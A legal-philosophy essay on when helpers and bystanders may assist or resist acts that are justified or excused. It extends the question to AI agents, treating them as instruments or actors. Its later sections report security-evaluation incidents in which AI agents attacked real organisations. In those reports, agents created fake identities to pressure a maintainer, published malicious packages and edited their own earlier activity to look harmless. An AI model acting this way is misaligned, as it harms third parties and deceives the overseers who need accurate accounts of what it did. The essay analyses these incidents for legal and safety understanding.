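Greenawalt's view has a different problem with helpers. Suppose another man in the crowd recognises Driscoll from an earlier arrest, sees that Young has misunderstood, and hands Young a bottle to hit Driscoll with. On Fletcher's and Robinson's views, this man can easily be convicted because he has knowingly helped with a wrongful attack. But if Young's attack is justified and anyone may assist a justified act, the man is innocent. Greenawalt can avoid this result by saying that a justification based on a reasonable belief covers only people who share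 the belief. But then justifications become personal to the actor, which is supposed to be true only of excuses.

Hurd replies that Greenawalt confuses two questions: whether an act is wrong, which depends on what morality permits and not on what the actor believes, and whether the actor is culpable, which depends on what he intended, knew or should have realised. In her example, a woman shoots a man circling her house because she reasonably believes he is a killer, but he has come to read the meter. Her belief is justified, but she has killed an innocent man. Hurd compares this with attempted murder. Courts do not pretend that a would-be killer who missed had succeeded in order to punish him. She argues that they likewise should not pretend that the meter-reader was an attacker in order to acquit the woman, because they can excuse her instead.

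Hurd also accuses Greenawalt of circularity. If an act is justified whenever the actor reasonably believes that it is justified, we still need to know what he is supposed to believe. This objection works against that formula, but Greenawalt could avoid it by saying that the woman is justified if she reasonably believes that the man is about to kill her, which is a belief about the man and not about justification. Hurd's better point is that evidence has to be evidence of something, so nobody can judge whether Young's belief was reasonable without first knowing what would have made his intervention right.

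Hurd allows one possible exception. Suppose that Samantha Lopez really was escaping from guards who meant to kill her, and that another guard, who did not know this, had pulled her out of the helicopter. On Hurd's general view, he would have acted wrongly but blamelessly. However, she accepts that a guard's role might make it right for him to stop every escape, even a justified one. If so, two people can fight each other even though both are acting rightly and neither has made a mistake.

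### Dan and Allan

Christopher argues that the objective view, on which the facts have to justify the act, contradicts itself. He imagines two men, Dan and Allan, who each reasonably but wrongly believe that the other is attacking. Neither has used any force until they strike each other at the same moment, each believing he is defending himself. Christopher claims that under either Fletcher's or Robinson's theory, each man's blow is both justified and not justified.

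Whether each man's blow is justified depends on whether the other's is. By the time they strike, both really are under attack. If Allan's blow is unjustified, Dan may ward it off, so Dan's blow is justified. But if Dan's blow is justified, Allan may not use force against it. This is consistent only if one man is in the right and the other in the wrong, but their cases are identical, so whatever is true of Dan must be true of Allan.

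A defender of the objective view could say that both men are merely excused, because each set out to hit someone who had done nothing. But then neither man has a right to ward off the other's blow, even though that blow is unjustified. Christopher argues that the only satisfactory solution is to abandon the incompatibility thesis, which says that at most one side in a fight can be justified.

A subjective theory, which bases justification on what each man reasonably believes, avoids the contradiction by justifying both. Christopher reports Fletcher's objection that it would also let a passer-by use force on behalf of either man, or even both. That gives the passer-by too much freedom. Dan and Allan need somebody to hold them apart until they see that neither is attacking, and Schopp's narrower version of the no-resistance rule would permit that.

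### When the facts justify an act and the actor does not know

In *R v Dadson* (1850), Dadson, an English constable, was guarding a wood from thieves. He saw a man, Waters, leaving with stolen timber, shouted at him to stop, and shot him in the leg when he ran. The law allowed a constable to shoot an escaping felon. Stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had two earlier convictions for it. Waters had them, but Dadson did not know that. The judges upheld Dadson's conviction because he had not known the fact that would have justified the shooting.

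Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that theorists can point to any other real case, though they have argued about invented ones for more than forty years. In an invented case he borrows from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose. She did not know that Earl was about to murder a business rival at another table and that killing Earl was the only way to prevent it.

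If only the facts matter, as Robinson holds, Jill is justified and Young is not, although he meant to rescue a boy and she meant to commit murder. Westen shows that Jill is still guilty of attempted murder on any of these theories, because she did everything she could to kill a man she had no reason to think dangerous. The dispute is only about whether to convict her of the attempt or of murder itself, and Robinson, Hurd and Westen all favour the attempt. A murder conviction would punish her for a death that was needed to save an innocent man.

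It is harder to settle what other people may do. Suppose a diner who has seen Earl's gun slides Jill's own gun across the table to her. Fletcher requires a justified actor to know the justifying facts. Jill does not know them, so she is not justified, and under the received rule the diner has helped with a wrongful killing. But he knew what was happening and acted to save a life. Schopp notes that in a case of this kind the helper seems both justified and unjustified. On Robinson's view the diner did nothing wrong, which is plainly the right result.

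A waiter who has seen only Jill's gun is less fortunate. If he tackles her before she fires, the rival will die, and on Robinson's view the waiter will have stopped a justified act. Yet he will have done what anyone would want a waiter to do when a customer aims a gun at a man eating dinner. However we judge Jill, we should judge the diner and the waiter by what each could see.

### A rule that nobody can follow

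Husak objects to the received rule on this ground. A helper often cannot know what defence, if any, the main actor has, so he has to guess. Husak cites Young as someone whose fate depended on guessing correctly. A theory of right action is supposed to guide people, and it cannot do that if they can apply it only after the facts come out.

Husak is inclined to think, for the same reason, that a reasonable mistake can justify an act, though he is not certain. He considers a medieval doctor who gives his patient the best treatment known at the time and withholds what later science recognises as a cure. The doctor acted wrongly if we describe him as failing to save a patient when a cure was available, but well if we describe him as applying the best medicine of his day. Both descriptions are true, but only the second points to advice he could have followed.

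Hurd also appeals to guidance and reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that people can avoid doing wrong only if the law specifies what is wrong, and that a law that described reasonable beliefs instead would give them nothing to aim at. But her view has awkward results. In another of Greenawalt's cases, John attacks Mike with a knife, Mike draws his own, and a very strong man called Arnold grabs both by the wrists. Hurd says that if Arnold was going to step in, Mike's knife was never necessary, so Mike was not justified in using it, even though he could hardly have been expected to know that Arnold would step in.

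Hurd and Husak are both partly right. A bystander needs to know which acts are wrong and what to do when he cannot tell whether an act is wrong. The standard rule covers only the first.

### An illustrative calculation

One way to answer the second question is to compare the harm each mistake would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interfering with a justified act does 30 units of harm and standing by during an unjustified one does 50. A pause that settles the question, such as asking the men who they are, does 5 whatever the answer. The bystander thinks there is a 60% chance that the act is justified.

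| | Cost if the act is justified (60%) | Cost if it is unjustified (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interfere** | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| **Stand by** | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| **Pause** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If pausing is not an option, the bystander should interfere, even though the act is probably justified, because standing by during a real attack is a worse mistake than interfering with a justified act. Interfering is better than standing by as long as the chance that the act is justified is below 62.5%. Pausing is much better than either, and with these numbers it is the best choice whenever that chance is between about 17% and 90%. He should therefore interfere or stand by without pausing only if he is fairly sure whether the act is justified.

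Pausing has an advantage only if it does little harm and helps the bystander tell whether the act is justified. Young could have asked a question, and a detective could have answered by showing a badge. But Penn saw a man with a helmet chasing his brother, and if he had spent long inquiring, his brother might have ended up in hospital. If the loss from pausing were 19 instead of 5, pausing would never be the best option.

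### Refusing, pausing and using force

Followed literally, the calculation would allow a bystander with no time to pause to break the kneecap of a man they believed was probably innocent, which is hard to accept. The expected harms of 30 and 50 fall on different people, and the detective has a claim-right not to be hit. Somebody else's danger does not cancel that right just because a punch would lead to less expected harm. Husak similarly argues that people may defend themselves even when doing so does not produce the best overall result.

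One could count hurting an innocent person as a greater harm. If interfering with a justified act counted as a harm of 200, interfering would be better than standing by only when the chance of justification was below 20%. This gives more sensible advice, but the advice now depends on the right, and the number only reflects how seriously we take that right. The calculation also leaves out any apology or compensation owed afterwards.

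Rights also explain why refusing to help requires less evidence than using force. A justified actor may have a claim that others keep out of the way, but he usually has no claim to their help or their tools. Someone who won't lend an iron bar because he doesn't understand the quarrel normally wrongs nobody, even if the borrower turns out to be justified. Husak observes that the right not to assist is the only right that a doubtful helper can be sure of having. He worries that the law will therefore encourage too much caution, and sometimes it would. A passer-by who sees a knife at the woman's throat should not refuse to lend the bar just because there is a faint chance that she started the fight. A person with a duty to help, such as a bystander whom an officer has lawfully summoned, also needs a better reason to refuse than vague unease.

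A bystander needs some reason for suspicion to justify a pause, because a pause can delay an arrest or a rescue. A modest doubt is enough to justify asking a question or calling the police, because doing so places little burden on anyone who is acting properly.

Force needs much stronger evidence because it infringes the target's rights unless he is liable to it, and because an injury such as a fractured skull cannot be undone. Force must also be necessary, and it usually is not if asking a question would settle the matter in time. Young might therefore still lose under New York's present law. Froessel voted to send the case back so that the lower court could decide whether Young had acted reasonably, rather than to acquit him. The more harm a rescuer is about to do, the surer he should be. Penn had reason to stop Cannon, but he had time to fetch a piece of metal from his car, so he may also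 have had time to shout.

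## Can an AI agent's act be justified or excused, and whose defence counts?

Every main actor so far has been a person whom a court could convict or acquit. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, to carry out a task, and no court can put one on trial. But anyone who comes across an agent copying a company's payroll records on somebody's instructions has much the same problem as Young had in the street, because they need to know whether the copying is a wrong before they help or interfere.

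Suppose an employee of a security firm tells an AI agent to find out whether an outsider could break into a haulage company's network. The agent scans the company's computers, finds a forgotten login page, guesses the password, copies ten payroll records as proof and writes a report. The agent receives the same instruction and runs the same commands in two versions of this case. In the first, the haulage company ordered the test. In the second, the haulage company has never heard of the security firm, and the employee hopes to frighten it into becoming a client.

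### Instrument, innocent agent or actor

The simplest description treats the AI agent as an instrument, like a burglar's crowbar. On this view, the employee entered the network using software. His act is the only one to judge, so only his defences matter.

When an adult sends a child to steal a purse, criminal law can also describe the child as an innocent agent and hold the adult guilty of the theft. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a person is guilty if, with the state of mind that the offence requires, he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do what the offence describes. Delaware's statute, reproduced by Pocket Law, uses almost the same words. A standard Illinois jury instruction, Illinois Courts' *Defendant's Responsibility For Act Of Another* (2016), applies the principle where the person who performed the act was, for example, insane, drugged or an infant.

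The criminal-law treatise chapter *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability* compares the innocent agent to a dog, and to a marionette whose strings the guilty party pulls. Some innocent agents lack the intent the offence requires, like a man who carries off a suitcase because a thief has told him it belongs to the thief. Others, such as children and the insane, have an excuse.

An AI agent does not fit the wording of this doctrine, because the *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include corporations and unincorporated associations but does not mention machines. This makes little difference to the employee. Someone who trains a dog to snatch purses commits the theft himself, so no doctrine about innocent persons is needed, and the same is true of someone who uses software to steal.

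Both descriptions are hard to apply when the agent does something nobody intended. Suppose the employee asks only for a summary of the haulage company's public website, and the agent breaks into the payroll system to make the summary more complete. He may have been careless, but he did not intend a break-in, so he has not committed an offence of intent through an instrument or an innocent agent. He is not an accessory either. The treatise section *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* explains that accomplice liability is separate from innocent agency and depends on how the parties were related in committing a specific offence, and here no other party could have committed one.

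*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents themselves. The law would have to recognise an agent's actions as the agent's own, but it would not have to give the agent rights or make it a legal person. The law already separates rights from duties for children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults.

O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that AI agents should refuse illegal instructions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Their proposal is aimed at what they call AI henchmen, loyal agents that obey the law only when doing so serves whoever instructs them. *Law-Following AI* answers the objection that an agent is only a tool with a thought experiment. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect a coming murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

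The knife example proves less than it seems to, because if such knives existed, the law could simply require manufacturers to fit the mechanism, as it requires carmakers to fit brakes. A duty on the agent adds something only if the agent can work out what the law requires in situations its developer did not foresee. O'Keefe and his co-authors think future agents will be able to do this, because language models can already reason about legal texts with some reliability.

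*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that systems trained by deep learning are not code in the usual sense, so developers cannot make unlawful conduct impossible just by writing the right rules into them. This is a serious objection to relying on design for safety, but we can still judge what agents do, since judgement presupposes that they can break rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for humans may overlook actions that are harmful only at the speed and scale of AI. A person who tries the haulage company's login page twice does no damage, but an agent that tries it a million times an hour might lock out every driver. The legal debate is still at an early stage, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which covers a meeting of more than forty scholars, does not try to state a consensus.

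### What each defence presupposes

The choice between these descriptions matters more for excuse than for justification. Whether copying the payroll records was justified depends on whose records they were, what the company had agreed to and whether the copying prevented some greater harm. These facts are the same whether or not the agent is a moral agent. An excuse denies that the actor is to blame, so an AI agent can have or need one only if it is the kind of thing that can be to blame.

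This is convenient for people who meet an AI agent, because under the received rule what they may do depends on whether the act was justified. Before disconnecting the agent, an engineer at the haulage company who notices the intrusion needs to know whether the company agreed to the test, but he does not need a theory of machine responsibility. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes a similar point about compliance, arguing that agents which take consequential actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

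Fletcher complicates this by requiring a justified actor to know the justifying facts, which makes justification depend partly on the actor's mind. Robinson's theory has no such requirement. *Law-Following AI* suggests that many legally relevant mental states are functional. An intention, for example, may largely consist in a disposition to act in ways that further some end. Courts could look for evidence of an intention in the agent's instructions, the information it received and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

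A deeper objection is that only responsible agents can act wrongly. A rock that falls on a man breaks no duty, and neither does a dog that bites him. If an AI agent is like the dog, its intrusion was neither justified nor wrongful, and the received rule does not apply to it. German lawyers take this view of animals. Hefendehl's lecture notes on self-defence, *Die Notwehr (Teil 1)*, explain that legal norms can be addressed only to humans, so an animal's behaviour cannot be unlawful.

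But under German law, an attack can be unlawful even if the attacker is not responsible for it. A small child or a deluded man can make an unlawful attack, although neither may be able to follow the norm he breaks. An AI agent that can read a statute and change its plan accordingly is in one respect a more suitable addressee of norms than a four-year-old. The child's membership of a human community and the prospect that he will become responsible may be reasons to treat him differently, but they are reasons for treating humans as special and don't show that only responsible agents can act wrongly.

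The objection also matters less when an agent is following instructions, because a person can do wrong by using an agent, just as he can by using a dog. The employee has a duty not to break into the network by any means, and we can judge his use of the agent even if we cannot judge the agent itself.

When an agent goes beyond its instructions, we can ask whether a person with the same information and authority would have been justified. *Law-Following AI* makes a similar comparison, suggesting that an agent that makes a false statement to obtain property might commit a "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish this from the human offence. The test would be whether a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. An agent that fails the test may not have done wrong in the full moral sense, but the person it is harming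 has no duty to put up with the harm.

### A human attack or a dangerous thing

In German law, how the agent is described can affect how much damage a defender may do. Self-defence under section 32 of the criminal code requires an attack, which Hefendehl defines as a threatened injury to a protected interest through human conduct. A person who sets a dog on somebody can therefore commit an attack, but a stray dog cannot.

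If no human is attacking and the danger comes from a thing, the defender can rely on section 228 of the Civil Code. As translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, it allows a person to damage or destroy a thing that threatens him or somebody else. The damage must be necessary to ward off the danger and "not out of proportion" to it.

Section 32 does not require the defender to weigh his interests against the attacker's, although courts expect restraint in some cases. Section 228 does require weighing, but it favours the defender, since the damage he causes may exceed the harm he averts as long as it is not disproportionately greater (Heinrich 2025). Suppose an agent is about to destroy records worth €10,000, and the only way to stop it is to wreck the computer it runs on. Under section 228, the defender could probably wreck a computer worth €15,000 but not one worth €200,000. If the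 computer's owner is using the agent to attack him, section 32 might allow him to wreck the €200,000 computer too.

An agent whose owner told it to destroy the records resembles a dog whose owner has set it on somebody, so section 32 applies. An agent that destroys them while carrying out a harmless instruction is more like a stray dog, unless the owner was careless. Hefendehl notes that careless conduct can be an unlawful attack, whereas on the prevailing view conduct that meets every duty of care cannot. The defender's rights may therefore depend on how carefully a stranger set up the agent, and the defender has no way of knowing that.

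Section 228 is also hard to apply to software, because section 90 of the Civil Code counts only physical objects as things. That covers a computer but not the agent running on it. A defender who deletes only the agent would have to rely on section 228 by analogy, or on another defence, even though he does less damage than by destroying the computer.

Hefendehl reports that a minority of German scholars read section 32, on self-defence, as requiring a blameworthy attacker. On their view, someone who defends himself against a blameless attacker should have at most the rights that section 228 gives against a dangerous thing. Most scholars reject this reading.

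In 2019, a court in the eastern German town of Riesa applied section 228 to a drone, even though a person was controlling it. The drone, which had cost €1,500 and carried a live camera, had followed a woman around her garden and frightened her children. Her husband shouted a warning and then shot it down with an air rifle, and the court acquitted him. TLfDI's *Private Kameradrohne über fremdem Privatgrundstück verletzt Privatsphäre* (2019), a press release from a state data protection authority, explains that the flight had infringed the family's privacy and property rights, and that no milder means would have worked at that height. The authority adds that the decision was based on one set of facts and that people who shoot at drones may hit somebody else.

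Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) had already examined a similar problem in American law in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*. They thought it obvious in most cases that people may use force against a robot that physically attacks them, so they concentrated on robots that trespass or appear to be spying. In a post for The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they proposed rules for both autonomous and remote-controlled robots. Froomkin explained in an interview, GE's *Robot Law*, that a person may damage a drone only if the drone's value is close to that of the harm it threatens. This rule is less generous to the defender than section 228, and it protects an expensive-looking drone more than a cheap one.

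Froomkin and Colangelo treat the robot as property, whether or not anyone is steering it, which works well for deciding when somebody may break a machine. They also rightly identify uncertainty as the difficulty. The University of Miami School of Law's *A. Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo on “Self-Defense Against Robots”* summarises their argument that seven problems in existing law all involve uncertainty, usually about what a robot can or will do. Their remedies include a ban on arming robots and clearer notice of what each robot can do. A mark on a drone would help bystanders as a visible badge helps them recognise a detective. But an agent on a network has no body to mark, and even with a notice of its capabilities, the engineer would not know whether his company had agreed to the test.

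### What an instruction can and cannot add

German rules at the time of the Riesa case generally banned camera drones from flying over homes unless the homeowner agreed, and the pilot's employer could not give that permission instead. Igor Barabash, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the firm's news service, Out-Law, that commercial pilots could face prosecution even if they were following their employer's instructions.

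Likewise, an instruction to an AI agent can pass on only the authority that the instructing party has. A householder can authorise a locksmith to open her front door, but a burglar cannot authorise him to open it, even if the locksmith believes that the burglar lives there.

*Law-Following AI* explains that American agency law imposes a similar limit on human agents such as employees. They have no duty to obey instructions that are unlawful or that exceed the instructing party's right to direct them. An order also does not relieve them of liability for an unlawful act, which is a stricter rule than the one for soldiers under Article 33.

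Some authority does not pass to others. A judge, for example, cannot have his clerk sentence people. An excuse does not pass to others either. If a gang threatens to kill the employee's son unless he has the agent break into the network, duress may excuse him, but the haulage company may still stop the agent.

When a permission is agent-relative, whether an act is permitted can depend on whether we describe the AI as an instrument or as an actor. Suppose the mother on the flooded river has a boat that steers itself, and she tells it to fetch her daughter before the two other children. If the boat is only an instrument, she is doing what she is permitted to do. But if it is an actor with duties of its own, it looks more like the stranger with a boat, who ought to save the two children first. The instrument description is more plausible here because the boat and the choice are hers, and it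 would be odd if she were permitted to save her daughter first only by rowing the boat herself. That description would be much less plausible if the boat belonged to a rescue service that owed all three children the same help.

Authority also determines who has a complaint if somebody obstructs an AI agent that is acting properly. *Law-Following AI* proposes that agents can have duties without rights. On that view, the agent need not have a claim-right against interference. Anyone wronged by the obstruction is a person or organisation behind the agent, such as a householder whose automatic lock somebody has jammed. Acting through an AI agent does not strengthen their claim.

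### The network test, with and without consent

When the haulage company has ordered the test, the agent strictly needs no justification. Breaking into a computer is generally an offence only if the access is unauthorised, so Fletcher's series of questions stops at the first one, as it does for surgery the patient has agreed to. A freelancer may help by supplying a list of common passwords. The company's engineer, who does not know about the test, may still block the agent, and he wrongs nobody by doing so because the company wants to know whether its defences work. Like the lawyer in court, the security firm is at liberty to try but has no claim-right to succeed.

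The consent covers only what the haulage company can consent to. Suppose its payroll system runs on another firm's servers, and the password that the agent guesses opens those too. The company cannot authorise an attack on those servers unless its contract with the other firm allows testing. An instruction from the employee to test everything the agent could reach would not change this. The company, the security firm and the employee can each narrow but not widen the permission before it reaches the agent.

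Without the company's consent, the same commands are an intrusion. If the agent is an instrument, the employee broke in. If it is like an innocent agent, he caused the break-in and bears the guilt. If it is an actor with duties, it has breached one of them, and he is still responsible for instructing it. The act is unjustified on all three descriptions, so the engineer may disconnect the agent, and a freelancer who supplies passwords knowing there is no contract is complicit in the employee's offence. The employee cannot plead necessity on the ground that he was exposing a weakness before criminals found it, because he could have telephoned the company and offered a test.

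Now suppose the employee gives the agent a forged letter in which the company agrees to everything. A human tester who reasonably relied on the letter would have a putative justification, and the agent might pass the reasonable-person test in *Law-Following AI*. The employee has no such defence, because he knows the letter is forged.

If a con man posing as the company's director had sent the letter, the employee might be innocent too. The employee is a person, so section 2.06(2)(a) could apply to the con man, who used him to set a machine to work. The haulage company has still not agreed to anything, and its engineer may still disconnect the agent.

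## What may a person do about an AI agent that is doing harm on instructions?

Besides disconnecting the agent or leaving it alone, the engineer at the haulage company can refuse it a password, ask who sent it, block its connection, report it or, if he has the skill, break into the computer it runs on. The more harm a response would do to someone who turns out to have been acting properly, the more evidence it requires.

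| Response | If the agent's act is justified | If it is not | If the person cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withhold help** | Allowed, unless he has a duty to help | Required, unless he has a defence of his own | Allowed on a modest doubt |
| **Demand proof of authority** | Allowed if a short delay does little harm | Allowed, but he need not wait for an answer | Usually the best choice if the harm can wait |
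| **Block it from his own system** | Allowed, unless he has agreed to let it in or it is preventing a greater harm | Allowed | Allowed if he can easily lift the block |
| **Report it** | Allowed if the report is accurate | Allowed, and a duty for whoever set it running | Allowed if he says what he does not know |
| **Shut it down** | Only for whoever runs it | Required of whoever runs it; others need necessity and proportion | Suspend it if nobody depends on it |
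| **Counter-attack** | Not allowed | Rarely defensible, and usually a crime | Not allowed |

### Why stopping software usually needs less justification

Stopping an AI agent often requires much less evidence than using force against a person, because nobody gets hurt, the agent can usually resume from a saved copy, and the person behind it loses some time. Gerald Young, for example, injured a man's kneecap to stop what he took for an assault. He would have needed much less evidence to justify pausing the scene for ten minutes and then letting it continue.

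In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, standing by during an unjustified act did 50 units of harm. If suspending the agent does 3 units of harm no matter what it was doing, the engineer should suspend it unless he is more than 94% sure that it is acting properly.

The argument fails when other people depend on the system. Suppose the same agent also schedules insulin deliveries to pharmacies, so that suspending it would do 60 units of harm. The engineer should then leave it running even if he is certain that copying the payroll records is wrong. He needs a narrower response, such as cancelling only the password that opens the payroll system.

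It also fails when the response damages someone else's machines. If he can delete the agent only by wiping a server that a hosting company's other customers also use, he infringes the rights of people who have done nothing to lose them. He would need a lesser-evil justification and might owe them compensation.

### Refusing and asking

In one recent case, refusing to help was enough to defeat an attack. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a security challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol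 took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused real-world harm, though it says several came close to causing it.

The maintainer did not need to know whether the contributors were people or software, or what anyone had told them to do. Nobody has a claim-right to have their code accepted, so the maintainer could have turned down good code too. A project that rejects a useful change loses little, because the contributor can explain it and try again, so Husak's worry that people who are unsure will refuse too readily matters less here.

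Asking the agent for proof would have been less reliable. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Proof of authority has to come from someone whose rights are at stake, through a channel the agent does not control. The engineer should therefore ask his own managers whether they ordered a test, rather than ring the number in a letter from the agent. The security firm can confirm only that it gave the instruction. If payroll records are leaving the network, he should block the agent before asking.

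### Does a user's permission bind the website?

Sometimes an agent has permission from someone, but not from the owner of the system it enters. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for its user. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed to enter the Amazon store. The assistant entered anyway when users asked it to, without sending the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

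Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit first suspended that order and then set it aside on 4 August 2026.

Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, began with the federal statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. He wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person under the statute, so someone else must have accessed Amazon's computers. He concluded that the user had. Comet runs on the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, although Perplexity's servers do receive screenshots and send instructions to the assistant.

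Judge Smith also noted that if Perplexity were the intruder, shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of aiding and abetting it, which he thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. But under his own reading the shopper is the main actor, so she is protected only if her access is authorised. The court addressed who entered Amazon's computers but did not decide whether the shopper's access was authorised, so its ruling does not establish that a user's consent is enough.

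The Ninth Circuit had earlier sided with the platform in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the court let Facebook revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had voluntarily shared their login details. Judge Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. He added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and he left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

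A member of a private library may send a friend to fetch her book, but the library decides whether to admit people who are not members. Her permission means only that the friend doesn't wrong her by using her card. Similarly, an Amazon customer can let an agent see her orders and spend her money, but she can't decide for Amazon who may use its computers. If Amazon blocks the agent, she has grounds to complain only if Amazon has promised to let her use one or a law requires it to.

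Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are best placed to do so, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Ten days later Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that this block and the amended complaint Amazon filed against Perplexity the next day both rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

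On 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). So the courts have not settled whether Perplexity may let its assistant into the store, but none of these rulings stops Amazon from trying to keep it out.

An owner is not always permitted to block an agent, however. Suppose a regional flood service's agent enters a private dam's control system without permission, in order to open a sluice before the wall gives way. Like the farmer whose cornfield stood between the fire and the town, the dam's owner is not permitted to stop the agent, although he can ask for compensation.

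### Reporting and shutting down

Reporting an agent can do more harm than blocking it, because the reporter does not control what happens next. A hosting company might close a customer's whole account over one complaint. A careful reporter therefore separates what he saw from what he suspects, and reports to somebody who can check.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had started the agents and could withdraw its instructions, so the staff did not first need to find out what the agents believed. An outsider who disabled the same machines would have been interfering with AISI's property, and would have had to show that no milder measure could stop the attack.

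Ending the runs did not undo what the agents had done. One had left accounts and files on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and later agents found and reused them. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove the accounts and files and warn the users the agents had contacted.

Whoever runs an agent has more reason than a bystander to report what it does wrong, because people cannot resist an attack they have not noticed. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations. Anthropic stopped its security tests on the day the review began and contacted the organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not detected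 anything.

### What the agents took to be in scope

In each of Anthropic's tests, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. It was told in the prompt that everything was a simulation without internet access, but not where it could look. In fact, the model could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew about.

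The three models reached different conclusions about what they could attack. Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in its reasoning it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unnamed research model also assumed the internet was simulated when it broke into a company's application, but it stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

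On this account, the models resemble a person with a putative justification, provided their false belief was reasonable. In July, Anthropic said the belief was arguably reasonable and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

Anthropic revised that view in a later assessment. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company now thinks its models interpreted evidence selectively and pursued their task recklessly. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

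The strongest evidence comes from experiments that reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident with altered information. The model acknowledged more risk of harm when given clearer signs that the environment was real, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fletcher holds that a reason justifies an act only if the actor acted on it, and these experiments come close to testing directly whether the model did. If weakening a belief hardly changes what the model does, the belief was probably not its reason for acting.

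Opus 4.7 does better on this test. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its assumption about the scope of the exercise apparently affected what it did. Its fault was almost never questioning that assumption. The research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

A human tester who behaved like Mythos 5 would have a weak case for calling it a reasonable mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on all four incidents having happened in tests built by one outside firm, and calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Both explanations can be true, because leaving internet access open was careless whatever the models did with it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

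The evidence about the agents in the British tests is less clear. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but other agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic plans its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts from those tests.

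The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked were entitled to resist, whatever the models believed, because they had not agreed to a test and nobody else could agree for them. The software registry's security system automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Removing it would have been right even if the model's mistake had been entirely reasonable.

### Striking back

Suppose one of these organisations had noticed the intrusion and broken into the computer it came from. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to other people's computers and intentional damage to them. It exempts authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work, but not victims who retaliate. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019, would have created a limited exception for victims, but it did not pass. Britain's Computer Misuse Act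 1990 also makes unauthorised access an offence and gives victims no special defence.

General defences such as necessity may still be available, but they rarely apply, because the victim can nearly always do something milder. Without entering anyone else's computer, the haulage company's engineer can cut his own network connection, cancel passwords, delete whatever the agent has left on the company's machines and keep a record for the police.

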